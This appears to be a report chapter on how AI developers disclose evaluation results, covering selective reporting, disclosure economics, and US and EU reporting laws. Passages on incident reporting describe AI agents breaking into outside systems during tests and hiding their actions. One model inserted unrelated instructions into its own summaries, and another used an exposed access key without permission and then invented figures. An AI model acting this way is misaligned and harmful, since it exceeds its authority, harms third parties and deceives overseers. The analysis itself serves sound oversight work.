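METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research illustrates the second problem. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also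 refused a small number of requests for data. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

A competitor can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture and are better placed to point out problems. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that access is worth little, though he wasn't answering Brookings. The reviewers' access still doesn't help a competitor that wants to examine the evidence itself.

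METR's published disagreements with Anthropic give outsiders some reason to trust its judgement, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published them. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

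METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. With that disclosure, a competitor knows which conclusions it is taking on trust, but it still doesn't have the missing evidence.

An evaluator might still soften its findings to keep its access. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though it says AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't resolve, but it still needs the companies' cooperation.

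Better records would make access more useful. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the harness, the targets, the model, its safeguards and the network access actually in force. If someone later discovered a faulty setting, the evaluator could look up which runs had used it and warn every affected customer. With such records, Anthropic might not have needed AI agents to work out which of its tests could reach the internet. But the evaluator would have to measure network access during each run, because an entry copied from the test plan would have shown no access.

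## What developers leave out, and why

When Anthropic redacted METR's report on its research, readers at least knew that something was missing. Most omissions leave no visible sign. A developer may run a test five times and publish one result, or run ten tests and publish six. Readers can then overestimate the model even if every published number is true.

### How choosing a result raises it

Suppose a developer runs the same test five times on the same model and publishes only the best score. If the scores vary by chance around the model's true average, following a normal distribution, the best one will be too high unless all five fall below the average, which happens only once in 32 times. On average, it will be 1.16 standard deviations too high. The published score is a real result, but a rival that repeats the test once will get a lower score five times out of six.

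The same thing happens if the developer chooses among five prompts, harness settings or model versions that are in fact equally good. The error grows with the number of results to choose from. The last column of the table uses the standard deviation of 5.4 points found across 23 identical runs of LiveMCPBench, the test of tool use.

| Equally good results to choose from | Average error of the best, in standard deviations | Average error on LiveMCPBench |
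|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.1 points |

Short tests make this worse because their scores vary more. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) includes an experiment with GEPA, a tool that generates many variants of a prompt-based program and picks the one that scores best. When GEPA scored variants on only 16 questions, the winners appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but on 600 other questions they gained 1.6 points on one task and 4.1 on the other. With 256 questions, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. GEPA also kept far fewer variants with the longer test (11 and 8, compared with 114 and 80), so test length may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

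Chance alone can produce errors this large. If 100 equally good variants each have a two-thirds chance of answering each of 16 questions correctly, the best score will average about 93%, which is 26 points above the variants' true accuracy.

Keeping some questions aside for the final score, as NAAIMES advises, avoids most of this error. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that developers who skip this step can turn near ties, or even slight declines, into apparent gains. However, the result then depends on how the questions were split. Statistical corrections also help, but according to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), nearly tied models remain hard to rank afterwards. A rival that knows how many results a developer chose from can therefore discount the winning score, but may still not know whose model is ahead.

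### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of a developer choosing which results to publish involves Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, and the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. They counted 27 private Meta models in the period before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

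To find out how much this could help a company, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. If the site's margins of error are 95% intervals, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

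Meta's variants were presumably not identical, so choosing among them may also have found a better model. Testing 27 versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development, but luck still inflates the winner's score, and a competitor that can enter only one model doesn't get the same advantage.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private models' final scores, so their study doesn't show how much Meta gained. Their simulation doesn't show this either, because they report in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

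*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, a rival that tested any one of those models could have failed to reproduce some of the scores, even with the correct settings.

### Choosing which tests to publish

A developer can also be selective about which tests it reports. Suppose two equally good models each lead on ten of 20 benchmarks. If each company publishes only the ten its own model wins, readers of either report will see a clear leader, even though neither company has made a false statement. A competitor can discover the omission only by reading both reports or running the missing tests.

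*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs across the industry that developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they report or published only flattering scores. It estimated models' abilities on nine benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score, and compared these with estimates from ten other benchmarks. Either practice should have made the models look better on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

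That is reassuring, but a comparison of only 19 benchmarks could miss a modest effect. The comparison also counted a benchmark as reported by the industry if at least one developer had published a result, which would hide differences in what each company chose to leave out.

A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. If it has five results that differ only by chance and reports the lowest, that score will be on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also describes a concern that companies might publish only results from tests with safeguards on, which would understate the danger if someone later found a way around the safeguards. A competitor that worries only about inflated scores could overlook scores that are too low.

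### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have argued that competitors and customers could defeat this kind of selection by being suspicious. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. The seller can then do no better than state the true number.

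The same reasoning can apply to developers. Suppose the quality of their evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and readers assume that each silent developer's evidence is of average quality for the silent group. If everyone stays silent, that average is 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. The average of the rest is then 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. The next average is 0.125, and so on, until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling.

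Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of information about his product, provided the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the information. In one equilibrium of that case, the salesman reports only the most favourable pieces, as many as the buyer can absorb. A launch table with room for ten benchmarks resembles this second case, even if its readers are fully rational.

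### Two ways to stay silent safely

Unravelling also stops early if publishing is expensive. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, gives the general condition. A developer whose quality is exactly at the threshold T must do equally well whether it publishes or not. With a disclosure cost of 0.1 and quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, this means

T − 0.1 = T/2

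so T is 0.2. A developer at 0.2 that publishes is left with 0.1 after the cost. If it stays silent, readers assume the average of the silent group, which is also 0.1. Every developer below 0.2 therefore keeps quiet. If the cost were 0.5 or more, nobody would publish.

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concluded that companies in a model with such costs disclose more than is best for society. Jovanovic warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent the facts. That assumption may well not hold for evaluation reports.

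Silence is also safer when readers don't know whether the company has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it wouldn't harm the business. In the standard model based on his work, some managers have nothing to report and can't prove it, so readers can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news.

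Suppose a developer holds evidence half the time. The silent group then consists of developers without evidence, whose average quality is 0.5, and developers with evidence below T, whose average is T/2. A developer at the threshold gains nothing by publishing when T equals the average of the whole group:

T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × T)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every developer that holds evidence below 0.41 stays silent. About 71% of developers publish nothing, but only 29% of those are hiding evidence, so a reader who assumes that a silent developer is hiding something will usually be wrong. Even if developers held evidence 90% of the time, those with evidence below about 0.24 would still stay silent. Google benefited from this kind of uncertainty about whether a developer holds evidence until September 2026, when it confirmed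 the Gemini break-ins.

### How well these models fit evaluation reports

The basic argument applies to a public benchmark that nearly everyone uses. The score is a single number where higher is better, publishing it takes almost no effort, and a competitor with access to the model can roughly check it. If a developer stops reporting such a score without giving a reason, its rivals should probably suspect the score is low.

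Evaluation methods fit much less well, mainly because outsiders often can't verify a description of them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with training data. Outsiders may be able to test whether a model saw a particular document, but they can hardly establish that the developer's list of data is complete without knowing what else to look for. Similarly, a competitor that reads "we ran the test five times" can ask for the five transcripts, but they won't show whether there was a sixth run.

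Many details of a method also don't make a model look better or worse. A temperature setting of 0.7, for example, is no more flattering than 1.0, so a developer has no obvious reason to hide it. About 94% of the entries in Reuel and colleagues' database lacked the temperature, so a rival can infer almost nothing about any one company from its absence.

Readers would also have to be as suspicious as the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using experiments in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. The first player usually revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Rival test teams get some feedback when they use a competitor's model, so they may read omissions more sceptically than customers do. But a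 developer that mainly wants to impress customers can still gain from staying silent.

Developers sometimes publish bad news, such as Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 compromised safety research tasks more often than older models. The simple disclosure models don't explain this well, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers one explanation. If companies' costs of disclosure vary in ways that outsiders can't see, and some companies even benefit from disclosure, unfavourable news will regularly come out. A developer might want a reputation for candour, or expect the news to leak anyway. Competitors therefore can't conclude that a report with many bad results comes from the worst company.

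### Dangerous questions and leaked answers

Secrecy may help developers look better, but they also have good reasons for it. One is that some test questions are dangerous in themselves. A question about why a virus experiment failed, printed with the correct answer, could help someone whose own attempt failed in the same way. An attacker could use a list of the steps that a model handles well to decide what to ask it. Once a developer publishes such details, anyone can read them, and the developer can't take them back. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that such worries may explain why none of the three reports it examined included a sample question.

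Redacting a question can avoid much of the danger of publishing it. Other developers can still see the format, the general skill involved and perhaps how the developer graded the answer, so they can judge whether their own tests measure something similar. For the hidden parts, they have to rely on a statement from an outside body. That statement is more useful if it is specific, such as "we reviewed all 33 questions and agreed with 31 of the answers" rather than "we reviewed the questions".

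The risk of misuse also justifies less secrecy than developers might claim. Developers have good reason to keep prompts that overcame the model's refusals private, but an attacker learns very little from the number of runs, the model version or the confidence interval.

Rival developers share a reason to keep test questions secret, because contamination makes a test useless to everyone. Asking competitors to leave published questions out of their training data would not prevent it, because copies would spread across the web. *GardenBench* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for builders of legal knowledge tests, who tend either to publish everything and risk contamination or to report their findings selectively.

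A developer can publish part of a test rather than all or none of it. Publishing one question from a 33-question test exposes 3% of it, and the developer can drop that question from later runs. A rival can then see what the questions are like but can't re-run the test. Publishing about a quarter of the questions, as Toptal did with its programming tasks, lets a rival re-run that part. A developer can also release the whole set after retiring it. A rival can then check the grading in full, but can repeat the original test only if the old model is still available.

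### Trade secrets

A developer would understandably rather show its methods to a university than to a rival. In STREAM's sample report, six researchers spend eight weeks finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, which a competitor could copy in an afternoon. If every company had to publish this work, each would have less reason to do it, and tests of dangerous abilities might get worse.

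Smith's lecture helps to explain why a company might publish a score but not the method behind it. Companies tend to disclose good news that is bad or neutral for competitors, such as progress on their own technology, and to withhold good news that would help competitors too. A high score shows that one company is ahead, while a better elicitation method could improve every company's results. The reports described earlier fit this explanation, although carelessness would produce a similar pattern.

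The argument that disclosure would give away a competitive advantage doesn't cover most of the missing settings. A company would probably lose no advantage by stating its maximum output length or how many attempts it averaged. For methods that are valuable, the developer can run the test with both its private harness and a public one, and publish both scores. A rival can then repeat the public result and see how much of the developer's lead depends on the private method, without learning what the method is.

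Two developers can also exchange details privately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their results in 2025 before publishing them. A rival that agreed not to copy the methods could read prompts and transcripts that neither company would publish, and look for faults that can be found only in the original records. Everyone else would have to trust the two companies, which may both prefer to correct faults without announcing them.

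### Legal exposure and partners

Legal risk is another reason to leave findings out. A developer that searches hard for failures and records what it finds creates far more documents that someone could later use against it in court than one that hardly looks. Publishing every finding could therefore leave the more careful company worse off, and its staff might respond by writing less candidly.

But silence also has legal risks. Smith notes that managers may disclose bad news because they fear being sued for withholding it, and some developers have legal duties to report. A developer can also limit what it reveals about itself. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes voluntary reports to government bodies but not to competitors. A report on a safety incident would describe the hazardous use, but not the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data.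 The paper describes anonymised reports as more suitable for other developers and outside experts.

An anonymised report would let a rival search its own records for the same failure, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, but the rival could not check the account or ask the company for missing details. Anonymity would also give little protection in such a small industry. If four developers used the same faulty test environment and one of them read about an anonymous case, it could narrow the source to the other three.

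Developers might also promise to report and then send very little. Under the proposal, each developer would pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. Someone would still have to decide what counts as good faith, which is difficult if nobody can tell how much a developer has withheld.

Developers sometimes leave out information because it belongs partly to someone else. An outside evaluator may sell the same test environment to several developers, so one customer's detailed report could spoil the test for the others and break a contract. After a break-in, the affected organisation may not want its name or weaknesses published. These are good reasons to hide the other organisation's materials and identity, but the developer can still describe what its own model did, and state what it left out and at whose request. A rival then knows what kind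 of evidence is missing and can ask that organisation about it.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI companies commonly justify limits on outside access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. A competitor can ask which specific detail each reason covers. A general appeal to security doesn't explain why a report omits dangerous questions, private prompts and also the number of runs.

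### Fixing the plan in advance

Redaction, sample questions and private exchanges don't stop a developer from choosing which results to report after seeing them. To make that harder, the developer can commit to a plan before the test and keep it secret until later, using a hash function. This is a mathematical procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one comma gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice create a second file with the same fingerprint.

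The developer first writes down the model version, the questions, the settings, the number of runs, and which score it will report. It adds a long random string to the file so that outsiders can't discover the plan by guessing likely versions and comparing fingerprints. Then it publishes the file's fingerprint somewhere it can't change the date. After the test, it releases the file, and any competitor can compute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. If the developer planned to report the average of five runs but reports the best of five, the competitor will notice. When the file contains dangerous questions, the developer can give it to an outside body to check instead of releasing it.

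A matching fingerprint proves only that the plan existed when the fingerprint was published and hasn't changed since. The developer may have run the test ten times beforehand and written its plan around the results. It may also have published fingerprints of 20 plans and later released only the convenient one. A public, numbered list of fingerprints, with a promise to release every plan, would expose any that were withheld, but someone would have to inspect the developer's computing records to rule out earlier runs.

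Paris and her co-authors argue more broadly that cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying claims about AI depend on unexamined assumptions that dishonest developers can exploit, which leads people to trust the results too much. A fingerprint carries this risk if readers take it as proof that the test was fair. It is more useful against an honest developer's habit of explaining away an inconvenient run than against deliberate fraud.

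A plan can be useful even if it is public and leaves out some details. In their review of the 2025 reports, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti recommended that developers publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal more risk than expected. Reuel and colleagues included such commitments in their reporting framework but left them to separate registration systems, because they didn't want to demand information that published documents rarely contain.

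Disclosure is simpler for public leaderboards because the organiser runs the comparisons and keeps the records. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every model a company submits, without letting the company withdraw it, and to limit how many private variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Competitors could then count the attempts behind a winning score. They could not count a developer's internal test runs, because the developer chooses which result to publish and keeps the only list of runs.

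## Rules and norms on publishing evaluations

No law requires an AI developer to publish a list of all its test runs. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make large developers document how they assess severe risks, but most of the detail goes to officials or auditors. Competitors can read only what the developer must publish, which is usually a summary.

### Three American state laws

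California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that build such models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

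These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps the framework required. They can meet this reporting requirement with a system card that contains the same information.

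SB 53 doesn't specify how much detail about methods a summary must include. A developer could probably comply with one paragraph stating that it had tested whether the model could help make biological weapons, that the model stayed below the threshold, and that one outside group was involved. A competitor would learn nothing from it about the prompts, the harness or the number of runs. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to match the industry's best practice.

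The summaries also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law doesn't cover scores for coding or medical advice unless they bear on such a risk. A developer can test a model for months before it has to publish a report, because the requirement starts when the model is released, and giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count as a release. The developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, but these are confidential.

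The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has most of the same requirements as California's law, but it also requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail". That requirement applies only to the developer's general procedures, so a summary of the test results is still enough. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

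The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. A competitor could then collect every company's results automatically. But a machine-readable summary can still leave out details such as the temperature or the number of attempts.

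Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may bar the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

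That is true of compliance, but less so of test scores. The auditor has to report whether the developer followed the law, how good its internal controls are, and what information the audit examined, but does not have to repeat tests or read transcripts. An auditor could confirm that a developer had carried out every assessment in its framework without noticing that a test environment had an open internet connection. Examining the controls closely might reveal the connection, but the law leaves how closely to examine them to general auditing standards.

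Illinois's governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. As of December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard because developers offer the same models in every state.

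### Redactions and fines

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. These redaction rules help readers notice omissions they would otherwise miss, but only if the developer wrote the information down in the first place. If a document never mentioned how many times the developer ran a test, the rules don't require the developer to explain that omission.

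The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's description of its tests as sealed would probably be exempt, since the company believed it.

Missing or misleading reports can lead to fines. California's Attorney General enforces fines of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York had planned fines of $10 million and $30 million before it amended its law. Every company that faces these fines has annual revenue of over $500 million. A first fine would cost it less than 0.2% of that, so bad publicity would probably worry it more.

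A competitor that finds a false claim in a rival's report can't sue under the New York or Illinois law, because both leave enforcement to the state. The competitor can only tell the Attorney General or publish what it found.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers to disclose much more about their evaluation methods than the American laws do, but mostly to officials. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the criteria, metrics and results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission's power to fine them began a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

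The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model containing evaluation results and random samples of inputs and outputs. A competitor with those samples would be able to look for refusals, shortcuts and grading errors. But the public gets at most a summarised version of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

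| Law | What the public can read | What only officials or auditors see |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same summaries in machine-readable form; from 2028, the framework and a redacted audit report | The same, plus unredacted documents for the auditor |
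| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summarised reports, where necessary | Evaluation methods and results; samples of outputs; incident reports |

### Promises and private exchange

Before these laws, developers' commitments to publish were mostly voluntary. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, committed to publishing safety frameworks and being open about how they applied them. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, and share it with governments instead. The commitments did not specify a format for test results or a penalty for noncompliance.

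The companies' current policies serve partly as legal documents. OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its EU model reports need updating. A competitor can check whether the reports it can see have changed, but may not know whether OpenAI has updated the version it gives officials.

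New York and Illinois also allow fines for companies that break their own frameworks. The state can fine a developer that promises to publish its full test settings and then doesn't, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of only "appropriate" disclosure. The laws therefore make existing promises more reliable but may discourage developers from making specific ones. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

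Developers can share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members could in principle tell one another things they would never put in a system card. But companies outside the Forum don't benefit, and outsiders can't see how much its members share. In 2026, Anthropic began searching its records because of OpenAI's public report. This suggests that developers still needed public reports despite being able to share information privately.

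### Late and missing reports

In 2025, several developers released important models without an accompanying report. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

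California's law would now make the first explanation harder to use, because a developer owes a transparency report as soon as it makes a new frontier model available to a third party for use, even if it calls the release experimental. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is harder to assess, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and developers rarely publish that figure. As a result, a competitor often can't tell whether a report was due.

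Reports on incidents have been late too. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026. OpenAI knew about it but published nothing until Reuters reported it in September. The company said it hadn't considered the episode a security incident, and that the behaviour resembled cases it had already described. It also confirmed an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it.

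The second part of that explanation is weak from a competitor's point of view. If a model repeats a known kind of misbehaviour in a new setting, other developers learn that the first case wasn't a fluke and that the earlier fix may not have worked.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures for incidents

In early September, OpenAI admitted that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six earlier cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that until then, OpenAI had often waited until it could combine several cases into one report or had added them to a new model's system card.

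Under the framework, any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI aims to publish |
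|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Large investigation, for complex cases that may involve outside parties | No fixed time |

A published report describes what happened, any harm, and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI may publish it before fixing the problem, so competitors can look for the same problem sooner. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes OpenAI as hoping the examples will help other developers identify problems in their own systems.

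The first six cases could do that. In one, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it wrote to continue its own work, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model found an exposed access key for a software service and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the earnings figures a user had asked for, it invented them. Another developer could search its own transcripts for both kinds of behaviour without access to OpenAI's models. It couldn't use the cases to estimate how often either behaviour occurs, because, as OpenAI warns, they aren't evidence of frequency.

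OpenAI published the summaries with unrelated instructions 38 days after discovering them on August 9, and the access-key case 114 days after discovering it on May 25. The framework didn't exist yet, so these delays don't show that OpenAI will miss its new deadlines. But publication deadlines can't help with behaviour that nobody has noticed. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model uploaded a file in October 2025 so that it could cite it. OpenAI discovered what seems to be the same case in May 2026, about seven months later, according to Financial Express.

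In its September 9 assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic promised a regular process, in addition to its system cards, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It also set requirements that outside evaluators must meet before they test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A competitor that uses the same evaluator may benefit from those requirements even if it never sees them.

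The two announcements differ mainly in how specific they are. OpenAI has named tracks and deadlines that a competitor can compare with OpenAI's later reports, while Anthropic promised criteria but did not say in its announcement what they were. Neither company gives outsiders a way to check which cases it decided not to publish. At OpenAI, an employee can ask for publication, but technical staff make the decision.

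### Whether the Irregular cases would have qualified

The state laws would probably not have required reports on the break-ins during Irregular's tests, even to officials. Under all three, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the break-ins, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its own cases.

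The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the agent tried to hide its actions. The laws exempt deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Officials would still have had to decide whether the breach materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even if a report had been required, other developers wouldn't have learned about the fault from it. California gives companies 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but all three exempt the reports from public-records laws. Each state will produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Competitors would have had to wait months for a summary, and it might not have described the fault.

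OpenAI's framework covers a wider range of behaviour, but whether it would have covered these cases depends on how a company explains them. Meta blamed the test environment, and Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Gemini "acted appropriately". A company that holds this view would have nothing to report under a procedure for reporting misalignment. Anthropic's cases would have been doubtful in July, when it mainly blamed the environment, and clearly reportable in September, after it had revised its explanation.

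The deadlines might not have helped either. Anthropic published its first three cases four business days after identifying them, and OpenAI published its Irregular case four business days after Irregular's notice. Both were faster than OpenAI's shortest deadline. Google stayed silent for about seven weeks, but its cases affected other companies, so they could have gone on the track that has no deadline. OpenAI has confirmed that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on that track.

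A rule could avoid the argument over causes by basing disclosure on what happened. For example, it could require a public notice whenever a model under test enters an outside system without permission, even if the company blames the test environment or considers the model's behaviour acceptable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly defines incidents by their effects. The first notice could be two sentences long, and the explanation could follow later. It could leave out victims' names, since victims might object and other developers only need to know what kind of system the model entered and how it got out of the test environment.

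### Uniform rules and formal compliance

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that major developers had begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Uniform rules would help competitors compare results. They would also protect candid companies, which can now look less safe than silent ones. If every company has to report the same events by the same deadline, each gains much less by staying silent.

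OpenAI similarly points out that the industry has no explicit standards for disclosing misalignment, and it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* already proposes 29 criteria for describing incidents. A shared format like this would make it easier to notice when several companies had used the same faulty test environment.

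The main objection is that companies may comply with the rule without telling readers anything useful. SB 53 makes this easy because its opening calls for standardised reporting, but its provisions require only summaries, with no standard format. California State Assembly staff described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach".

Financial reporting provides some evidence for the objection. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence studied American companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The reports became longer and more repetitive, with more standard wording and fewer specifics. New disclosure requirements explained most of the added length. System cards could easily develop the same way, because lawyers worried about misleading statements will often prefer a vague sentence that has already passed review to a new, precise one.

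Mandatory disclosure can also fail without enforcement, even when the rules are precise. Since 2007, American law has required many clinical trials to report their results in a public database with a set format. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that only 41% of 4,209 trials due to report had done so within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all. Regulators could have issued fines for late reporting but had not. The set format did, however, let these outside researchers count the missing reports.

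Developers' transparency reports would be harder to count, because outsiders often don't know which models the law covers or which tests a company ran. A public list of covered models would solve the first problem. For the second, a rule could require a few entries for every reported test, including the model version, the number of runs, the safeguards, and the network access confirmed by measurement. Companies would still write vague prose around these entries, but other developers could see immediately if one was blank.
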